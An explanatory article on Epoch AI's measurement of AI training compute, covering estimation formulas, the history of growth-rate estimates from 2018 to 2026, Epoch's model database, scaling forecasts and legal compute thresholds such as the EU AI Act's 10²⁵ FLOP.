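# Epoch AI and the measurement of training compute trends

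## Training compute and how it was measured before 2022

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that gathers data on artificial intelligence, including the chips, data centers and investment behind it. It began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who compiled details of hundreds of machine-learning models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the volunteers founded the institute after the success of their 2022 paper on training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Epoch's central number is still the growth rate of training compute, which it estimated in 2026 at about 5 times a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% range of 4 to 6 times.

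Small differences in the annual growth rate of training compute compound into large differences within a few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives a rate of about 5 times a year, and projects that if the trend holds until 2030, developers could train the largest models with roughly 3,000 times the compute of early 2026. Over five years, a rate of 4 times a year would give about 1,000 times the compute, and 6 times a year nearly 8,000. In episode 37 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research, the host asked Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, which numbers people should memorize to get a quantitative sense of the field. Sevilla named this growth rate first.

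"Compute" here means computing power as a measurable input to AI. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a chip's speed, and people often confuse the two because they are spelled alike. Older papers often use the petaflop/s-day, which is the work a machine does in one day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, and by convention it covers only the final training run. Developers usually run many experiments first, but their papers seldom report how much compute those used.

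An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run in its 2026 summary, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little over three orders of magnitude more. If training compute grows by a factor of g per year, it doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. Compute that grows by a factor of 4 per year therefore doubles every 6 months, and at a factor of 5 it doubles every 5.2 months.

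### Why forecasters chose compute

Compute is one of three inputs to a better model, along with data and algorithms. Forecasters favored it partly because performance tracks it. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's prediction error to its size, training data and compute. Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the error of language models falls smoothly along such curves. OpenAI acted on this result when it developed GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving, and with using scaling laws to guide decisions about its size and data.

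Compute is also attractive as a measure because people can count it, whereas nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually infer algorithmic progress as the gain in capability that growth in compute leaves unexplained, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares to how economists estimate productivity growth. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates and found figures from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the sources of one well-known estimate, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, their experiments and the literature together accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the gain they could reconstruct came from two changes whose benefit grows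 with compute, so part of what looked like steady invention may have been due to growth in compute. Because researchers start from compute when they infer algorithmic progress, any error in the compute figures also affects that estimate.

### Counting operations

When a developer describes a model's design and its training data, an analyst can work out how many operations the training needed. For a transformer, the design behind most large language models, the count reduces to a short formula:

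training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The backward pass works out how to correct the parameters. For each layer of the network, it needs one set of derivatives for how the error changes with the layer's parameters and another for how the error changes with the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue to the layer before. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each set takes about as many operations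 as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about four operations per parameter, bringing the total to six.

GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters, usually rounded to 175 billion, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens and then by six gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the figure Brown and colleagues give.

The formula is an approximation and has known errors. It leaves out the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another. Brown and colleagues estimated that this was typically less than 10% of the total for the models they examined. The formula also assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Google's T5 uses only half, so Brown and colleagues gave it a multiplier of 3. Many later models have a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through a fraction of the network, so analysts count only the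 active parameters.

Such details can matter in a small model like the original transformer of 2017. It had 213 million parameters and roughly 7.5 billion training tokens, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page for its database, adds up the operations layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from about 60 million parameters in lookup tables, where the computer fetches a row and does no arithmetic.

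The formula is still in use. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to ordinary training and extends it to reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. Generating an answer takes 2 operations per parameter per token for the forward pass, and learning from it takes the usual 6. A common variant also runs the answer through a fixed reference copy of the model, which adds another 2. The multiplier rises to 8, or to 10 with the reference copy, and the analyst needs to know how many tokens the model generated during training as well as how many it read.

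### Estimating from hardware

An analyst who lacks those details can start from the machines:

training compute ≈ chip-time × peak speed × utilization

Chip-time is the number of chips multiplied by how long they ran. Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilization is the share of that peak that the training run achieved. It always falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory or other chips.

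Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that generates images. OpenAI wrote that training the iGPT-L version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, or days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. The V100 peaks at 125 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At 30% utilization, with 86,400 seconds in a day, the training compute is 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

In that product, only the chip-time came from OpenAI's description of the run. Epoch assumed the utilization, and it assumed the 16-bit format because a large company training a model in 2020 would probably have used it. At 50% utilization, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. Measured rates vary that much. Epoch AI cites 25% for GPT-3, 43 to 52% for a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that set out to maximize the figure, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. The number format can matter more than utilization.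 MedBERT's developers reported training their medical model for a week on one V100, but didn't report the format or whether they used the chip's specialized circuits. These omissions alone make the estimate uncertain by a factor of four.

Epoch therefore prefers to count operations when it can. When developers disclose too little about a model for either approach, Epoch sometimes infers its training compute from benchmark scores.

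### The first measurements

Both methods come from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They plotted 15 systems, from the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet to DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Compute in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. (The post originally said 3.5 months, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, and that figure still turns up.) Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have yielded a sevenfold rise over the same period. Faster chips explained part of the growth, but Amodei and Hernandez attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

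They aimed to be right within a factor of 2 to 3, and where they had enough information they estimated the same system both ways. Five of their results, in petaflop/s-days:

| System | Counting operations | Hardware method |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq (translation) | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG (images) | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 (speech) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search (network design) | 22 | 31 |

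The two methods agree well, though some of the agreement depends on inside knowledge. Amodei and Hernandez normally assumed 33% utilization but used 50% for Deep Speech 2, which Amodei had helped to build. At 33%, the hardware estimate would have been about 0.16, roughly half the counted figure. A sixth system, Google's neural translation model, had no cross-check. Amodei and Hernandez knew that the production version had used 100 to 1,000 times more data than the research version but had made one pass through it instead of ten, which implied 10 to 100 times as much compute. They multiplied the research figure by about 32, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, so that point on the graph could easily be off by a factor of three.

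The choice of systems is a bigger worry than the arithmetic. Amodei and Hernandez picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time. An appendix to their post lists important work that used very little, including the original transformer at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. Ben Garfinkel, in AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, pointed out that the trend describes only the best-resourced projects. That is the right measure if progress depends on what the single richest team can do, but the trend implies rather little if progress depends on the computing power available to a typical talented researcher.

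In November 2019 Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever extended the OpenAI series back to 1959 by adding ten older papers, starting with one on the perceptron, an early neural network. They found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, in line with Moore's law, and that booms and busts in AI funding had little apparent effect on the trend. Many of the old papers omitted details of the computers involved, so the four researchers aimed for only the right order of magnitude. That is precise enough over such a long period, because doubling every two years from 1959 to 2012 amounts to growth of about eight orders of magnitude, and a tenfold error at one end would shift the doubling time by only about three months.

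In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models to the OpenAI data and argued that growth had stalled after Amodei and Hernandez published. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) summarizes Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the most compute-intensive model of 2017. That put the doubling time for 2018 to 2020 at more than two years. Had compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have risen roughly 500-fold in the 31 months between the publication of AlphaGo Zero and that of GPT-3. An error of a factor of two or three in either model's compute estimate could change the 1.5 to 1 or 4, but not to anything near 500. The comparison's weakness is its starting point, because AlphaGo Zero used an exceptional amount of compute for its year and measuring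 from it will tend to show slow growth.

By the end of 2021, published estimates of the doubling time for training compute ranged from 3.4 months to more than two years. Over five years, the faster rate multiplies compute by about 200,000 and the slower one by less than 6. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser used the 3.4-month figure to project training costs in a January 2022 report, and concluded that such growth was unsustainable and might already have begun to slow. The analysts behind the conflicting estimates had counted different systems over different years, and Sevilla and colleagues later argued that such small samples had combined two separate trends. Errors in the individual compute estimates cannot explain the conflict, because a threefold error at one end of the OpenAI series would change its doubling time only to about 3.1 or 3.7 months.

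## The 2022 study of three eras and its 2024 revision

Sevilla and colleagues tried to settle the disagreement by gathering data on 123 machine-learning systems published between 1952 and 2022, about three times as many as in earlier datasets. In their data, training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every 6 months after that. A separate group of very large models appeared in late 2015. The six-month doubling time has held up well, but the separate group has held up less well, and Epoch defined the largest models differently when it repeated the analysis in 2024.

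### Building the dataset

To count as a "milestone" model, a system had to learn from data, and its paper had to report experiments and advance the state of the art. The system also had to meet at least one notability criterion: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important improvement on the best earlier result, or deployment in a notable setting. Sevilla and colleagues relied on their own judgment for models from 2020 onward because recent papers had had little time to collect citations.

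They then removed models with unusually low compute, defined as those whose log compute was more than two standard deviations below the average for models of about the same date (a Z-score below -2). This removed five of the 123 models, many of them from young research areas such as poker and hide-and-seek. They kept unusually large models because those were pushing the limits of the field.

Each trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of compute against publication date. A slope of 0.63 orders of magnitude a year means a doubling time of 5.7 months. Sevilla and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which meant drawing a random sample from their data, refitting the line, and repeating this 1,000 times. Each time, they also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, because their two estimation methods had differed by up to about a factor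 of two on the same systems. The range is the middle 95% of the results. This procedure covers errors that vary at random from model to model, but it would miss an error that grew steadily over the years, which would change the slope of the line.

| Trend | Models | Doubling time (months) | 95% range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5× |
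| Regular-scale models, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3× |
| Large-scale models, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3× |

Sevilla and colleagues named the three periods the Pre Deep Learning Era, the Deep Learning Era and the Large-Scale Era. The doubling time before 2010 roughly matches Moore's law, but it is based on only 19 models from almost six decades. It appears in the paper as 21.3 months in the results, 20 in the abstract and 18 in the conclusion, all well inside the range.

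The evidence for the acceleration around 2010 is much stronger. Many histories date the deep learning revolution to AlexNet in 2012, but Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010 because researchers were already training large neural networks on graphics chips by then. The choice makes little difference, because the doubling time for regular-scale models is 5.6 months measured from 2010 and 5.7 months from 2012. Training compute doubled every 6.0 months for vision models and every 4.8 months for language models. Only the 13 game-playing systems followed no consistent trend, and two of them later accounted for much of the difficulty in interpreting the data.

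### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues picked the large-scale models by looking at the graph, then found a cutoff that would reproduce their choice, a Z-score above 0.76 for models after 2016. They disclosed this and said they lacked confidence in the distinction. They listed 13 models, including DALL-E and OpenAI Five, that could reasonably fall on either side.

They also tried lower cutoffs. At a cutoff of 0.76, 20 models counted as large-scale, and their training compute doubled every 10.3 months. At 0.54, 32 models did, and the doubling time rose to 11.6 months. The same change raised the doubling time for regular-scale models from 6.0 to 6.7 months. The growth rates therefore don't depend much on the cutoff.

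That is weaker support than it may seem, because a cutoff divides any set of points into an upper and a lower part, whether or not two groups exist. In a bell curve, about 22% of values lie more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. The cutoff put 20 of 83 models (24%) in the large-scale group, close to what a single population would produce. Two distinct populations would also tend to leave a gap at the boundary, but 12 models lie between 0.54 and 0.76 standard deviations above the mean, about twice as many as a bell curve would put there.

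The data can also be read as a single trend that slowed down. Sevilla and colleagues tested both readings against OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time by limiting their own data to the same period, from AlexNet in September 2012 to AlphaZero in December 2017. Their 31 models from that period doubled every 3.7 months, so the two datasets agree where they overlap. The 62 later models doubled every 4.5 months. Amodei and Hernandez had either measured a fast period that then ended, if there was one trend, or mixed regular models with the first few members of a much larger class, if there were two, which made their line too steep.

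Sevilla and colleagues had two reasons for favoring two trends over one. First, they thought the large-scale trend better predicted developments after 2017, when the single fast trend clearly failed. Lyzhov had calculated in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) that staying on the fast trend would have taken a model with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3. Second, they thought a sharp change in funding explained the large models. Outside estimates, which they warned were rough, put the cost at $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

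The funding argument explains why some models used far more compute than their contemporaries, but it doesn't establish that those models had their own growth rate. Growth also slowed among the large-scale models themselves. Their training compute doubled every 3.0 months up to AlphaZero and every 8.7 months after it. The 9.9-month figure combines both periods.

Splitting the data by date has its own problem, because the doubling time for all models over the whole period from 2012 to 2022 was 5.7 months, longer than in either part. This is possible because the fitted line for the earlier years ends near 10²¹ FLOP, while the line for the later years starts near 5 × 10¹⁹, a twentyfold drop. With so few models, a growth rate over four or five years depends heavily on which systems happen to fall near the ends.

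Sevilla and colleagues suggested several possible causes for the apparent slowdown among large models, though they said it might be noise because they had data on so few of them. A global chip shortage had pushed the price of graphics chips in Germany and Austria to as much as three times the list price in 2021. Training across thousands of chips also required scarce engineering skill, budgets may have reached a ceiling, and companies may have kept their largest models secret.

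Sevilla and colleagues noted that the dataset as a whole favors models described in English-language academic papers and has little information on closed commercial systems. A larger sample would include more obscure models and more models trained with less compute. If those were spread evenly over the years, they would lower the trend lines without changing their slopes, but obscure papers from recent years are easier to find than old ones. The researchers expected this imbalance to lengthen the pre-2010 doubling time slightly.

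### The 2024 revision

Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for models published between 2010 and May 2024. The original paper had 98 estimates for the years from 2010. Epoch AI now called the milestone models "notable" and expressed growth as a yearly factor.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7 to 4.6 |
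| Frontier models (top ten) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Frontier models, after the slowdown | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1 to 7.3 |

The training compute of notable models as a whole grew by 4.1 times a year, a doubling time of 5.9 months, which is almost the same as in the 2022 study. Too few models have been published since that study to test the trend on their own. Their training compute grew by 4.4 times a year, but the 90% range is 1.5 to 11.8, equivalent to doubling times of 20 to 3.4 months.

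Training compute for language models at first grew much faster than for other models because it started low. By about the time of GPT-3, the largest language models had caught up with the largest models of any kind, and their growth slowed to about 5 times a year. Epoch found similar rates within single companies. Compute for the top models grew about 5 times a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7 times a year at Meta, though all three estimates had wide ranges. Epoch recommended 4 to 5 times a year as a summary of recent growth.

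The growth rate for frontier models depends more on definitions. Epoch replaced the Z-score cutoff with a simpler rule, which counts a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. On the new data, the old rule gives growth of 3.7 times a year since 2010, and the new rule gives 5.3. The old cutoff moved with the average of the dataset, so small models could affect which large ones qualified, which can't happen under the new rule. The choice of ten makes little difference, since Epoch tried every number from 5 to 20 and got between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year.

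Growth at the frontier, however, slowed around 2018. A line that bends there fits the data much better than a steady 5.3 times a year, and growth after the bend is 4.2 times a year. Epoch tentatively suggested that researchers in the early 2010s could scale up quickly because they were using far less computing power than they could have obtained, but that beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to build.

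Lohn's *Scaling AI* (2023) had already found a slowdown in Epoch's data, using only models with at least 10% of the compute of the previous record holder. A bent line scored 32 points better than a straight one on the Bayesian Information Criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, and Lohn treated a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence. He also pointed to the gaps between OpenAI's GPT models, which had lengthened from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000. He thought it unlikely that anyone could train a model large enough to continue the trend of most of the 2010s. Epoch agreed that growth had slowed but objected that his selection rule was sensitive to outliers. Under that rule, one enormous model raises the threshold for every model after it.

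### The two AlphaGo systems

The outliers that mattered most were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two of DeepMind's Go programs from 2017. Epoch considered them atypical, since most of their compute had gone into simulating games to generate training data, and left them out when it calculated the 4.2 figure. They come just before the bend, so including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, at 3.3 times a year (2.8 to 4.1).

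The shape of the fitted curve matters about as much. If the line can jump as well as bend at the break, estimated recent growth is 4.8 times a year without the two systems and 4.4 times with them. Depending on these two choices, the estimated doubling time for frontier compute since 2018 ranges from 5.3 to 7 months. All four versions fit the data far better than a single straight line, so the slowdown is well supported, though its size is uncertain.

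Sevilla and colleagues had run into the same problem in 2022. When they looked only at models that set a new record for compute, the post-2016 trend line explained 66% of the variation with the two AlphaGo systems included and 93% without them.

Epoch has since sharply cut its estimates for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. In April 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) still listed models above 10²³ FLOP "from AlphaGo to Gemini". Lyzhov's comparison with GPT-3 implied about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Epoch's later table of notable models lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 300 times less, and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰. The table includes no explanation for the change, but the new figures may leave out the simulated games.

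On the new figures, neither system is an outlier. The model with the most training compute before 2018 is Google's 2016 translation system, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and GPT-3 used 47 times as much. This removes the near-standstill that Lyzhov saw between 2017 and 2020, along with some of the evidence for a distinct large-scale trend. The same table gives growth of 4.7 times a year (4.3 to 5.2) for 428 notable models since 2010, although Epoch's headline above it gives 4.4. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, last updated in September 2025, describes a doubling "roughly every six months", so the overall rate has barely changed since 2022.

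### Checking the rates against later models

Epoch also tested whether its rates could "retrodict" the largest models of 2023, that is, predict them after the fact from GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and came out in May 2020, 2.8 years before GPT-4 and 3.5 years before Google's Gemini Ultra. At 4 times a year, the expected compute for GPT-4 is 3 × 10²³ × 4^2.8 = 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same calculation works for the growth rates from the earlier studies, which Epoch didn't include in its test:

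| Growth per year from GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 (10²⁵ FLOP) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3× (large-scale trend, 2022 study) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4× | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 5× | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 11.5× (3.4-month doubling, OpenAI 2018) | 28 | 160 |
| Epoch's estimate of actual compute | 2.1 | 5.0 |

Both models fall between the 4× and 5× predictions. The 2022 large-scale trend, which should have been the best guide to the biggest models, is too low by factors of about 7 and 9. The regular-scale rate of 4.3 times a year would have been much more accurate.

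This is a weaker test than the close match suggests. Epoch had fitted its rates to data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Using only models published before June 2020, it got 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models, which would put GPT-4 between 0.8 and 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The actual compute is uncertain too. Epoch bases its figure for GPT-4 on secondhand reports and grades it Speculative, meaning the 90% range extends a factor of 31 either way. That range is consistent with growth from GPT-3 of between 1.3 and 15 times a year.

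Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is a fairer test because it came after Epoch had published the rates. Starting from GPT-3, training compute would have reached about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by that month if it grew 4 times a year, and 1.1 × 10²⁷ if it grew 5 times a year. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶, again between the two and nearer the lower one. Lohn was right that the pace of the 2010s would not return, but growth of about 4 times a year continued for at least a year and a half after his report.

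*Trends in AI*, as updated on November 5, 2026, still lists training compute for frontier language models as growing 5 times a year, which is at the upper end of the range in Epoch AI's 2024 summary. The current rate covers the years since 2020 and describes the five largest language models at any time instead of the ten largest. Their compute has risen about 10,000-fold over that period.

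## The Epoch AI database and its use in forecasts and laws

Sevilla and colleagues released their 123-model dataset with the 2022 paper and kept adding to it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, it covered more than 3,700 models by November 24, 2026. Forecasters now use it, and European and British officials have paid its curators for advice.

### From a dataset to an institute

*Announcing Epoch*, Epoch AI's 2022 launch post, lists seven founders: Jaime Sevilla, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. They planned to collect data on trends in machine learning and use it in models of when AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Rethink Priorities, an established research nonprofit, was the project's fiscal sponsor, which means it received funding on the project's behalf.

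Most of that money has come from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. It gave $1.96 million in June 2022 and had given about $48 million in all by October 2026, nearly half of it in that month. This is roughly 96% of the total listed in Epoch AI's *Our funding*, which includes every donation of $70,000 or more.

Epoch also sells research and evaluations. Its clients include the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the EU AI Office, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, whose models it measures. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and Epoch disclosed the funding to contributors only if they asked. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla called this a mistake, and it is the one acknowledged lapse. The compute figures are easier for outsiders to check, since anyone can download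 them along with notes on how Epoch reached many of the estimates.

### What the database records

Epoch AI's *Records* illustrates the database's fields with Llama 2-70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023. The entry gives the model's developer, size, data, chips and license, and its notes include two estimates of the training compute. The first is based on the 1,720,320 chip-hours that Meta reported on Nvidia A100s, which at 40% utilization comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The second counts the operations needed to train 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens and comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about 9% more.

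Few entries are that complete. Of 3,731 models, 1,429 have a figure for training compute and only 63 have one for utilization, which strongly affects estimates made with the hardware method. Epoch marks 1,128 models as notable and 138 as frontier models.

A model gets into the database if reliable documents show that it exists, if it learns from data, and if someone actually trained it. To count as notable, it must also meet at least one further test. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* gives these, as of June 2026:

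- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher
- more than a million monthly users
- the best result of its time on a recognized benchmark or a comparable test
- historical significance, or equal importance in the judgment of Epoch's staff

The citation threshold was 1,000 in the 2022 paper, and Epoch AI's main database page still lists that number. The cost test was added after 2022. Recent models can now qualify by being expensive, which hardly any model from the early 2010s could have done. Because cost depends largely on compute, this should make the compute of notable models appear to grow a little faster, but the effect is probably small, since the measured rate has barely changed since 2022.

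Selection distorts counts of models much more than it distorts growth rates. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable. When a developer releases a family of models, Epoch prefers the version that used the most compute. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010, with only 215 entries from that earlier period. The notable-model trend therefore describes prominent, well-documented and often large models, and provides little information about typical ones.

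The AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, relies heavily on Epoch AI's database. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the Index, uses a copy from February 12, 2026 to chart notable models by country, sector and openness. It warns that the dataset is not a census. It concludes that industry produced more than 90% of notable models in 2025, and that training compute kept rising after leading companies stopped reporting parameter counts.

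The chapter also reports that fewer notable models appeared in 2025 than in 2024, and its charts show a fall from 98 to 95. The chapter counts 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025, while Stanford HAI's web summary gives 59 and 35. The decline is uncertain because these two versions differ by 14 models, far more than the reported fall. Epoch can also take months to add less prominent models, so a count made in February is likely to miss some from the previous year.

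### Forecasts

In 2024 Epoch used its own trend to ask how long the growth could last. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* extended growth of 4 times a year to the end of the decade, which leads to a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4. It then estimated the largest run that each of four possible constraints would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest training run (FLOP) |
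|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (unavoidable delays within each training step) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power is the tightest constraint. Epoch started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips drawing about 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would need 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that gain, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Plans for single campuses reached 5 gigawatts, but Epoch judged that a company could spread the work over several sites.

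The study concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible, but left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a follow-up from September 2025, again found that growth could continue. It said the most likely reasons for a break in the trend were investor sentiment, regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and a change in how companies develop AI.

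Outside forecasters have often used other Epoch figures. In *Compute Forecast*, Romeo Dean (2025) projected the computing power behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI systems automate AI research. Dean took a 1.35-fold annual improvement in chip efficiency from Epoch's hardware data and checked estimates of who owned the chips against Epoch's ranges. Combined with Dean's estimate that chip production would grow 1.65-fold a year, this implied that the world's AI computing power would grow about 2.25-fold a year. The leading company's share would also grow 1.5-fold a year, so its computing power would grow 3.4-fold a year.

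Dean did not make the forecast by extrapolating the trend in training compute, so the two can be compared. Dean projected that the leading company would finish a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in February 2026. The largest run in Epoch's 2026 summary is still Grok 4, which used an eighth of that. Either the forecast was too high or a company has not disclosed a much larger run.

### Thresholds in law

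A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first major one, 10²⁶ operations, in October 2023. Companies had to notify the government of training runs above the threshold, report how they protected the finished model, and share the results of safety tests (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The following month, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch estimates was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

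| Instrument | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The two state laws reserve their heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers that exceed a compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

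The AI Act and SB 53 both count compute used outside the final training run. Recital 111 of the Act includes all computation meant to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and generating synthetic training data. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 follow the Act's cumulative approach and treat 10²³ FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video. A company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute.

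Heim and Koessler would have preferred to count only the first large training run. They argued that including fine-tuning would complicate measurement for little gain, because it usually adds about 1% to the total, and the highest figure they knew of for a large model was 14%. Their argument has since become less convincing. Dean estimated that reinforcement learning and other post-training already took about 40% of OpenAI's training compute in 2024, and expected the share to rise.

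The executive order, the AI Act and the two state laws all set thresholds as a number of operations, but none names Epoch as the source. Their use of this unit is weak evidence that Epoch influenced them, because researchers were measuring training runs in operations before Epoch existed.

Epoch's documented connection with EU law is in how the EU applies it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study on the AI Act for the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, has four authors, including Sevilla and Heim. It proposes that companies notify regulators when they commit resources to a training run, before the training itself, and that officials review the threshold regularly. The study was part of a wider project with outside experts, which informed the July guidelines, according to the Joint Research Centre (2025). Epoch also lists technical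 consultations for the EU AI Office in 2026. Legislators had settled the 10²⁵ figure before the project began in September 2024, so this work does not show that the EU took the figure from Epoch.

### How many models cross the thresholds

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as training compute grows. In mid-2025, Epoch AI searched recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and popular model downloads, and identified 33 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It could not rule out that another 22 also exceeded it. Epoch rated its compute estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33, so the number of models over the threshold was uncertain.

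Two forecasts from spring 2025 projected how the numbers would grow:

| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | about 30 | 10 to 80 |
| Epoch | 10²⁶ | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
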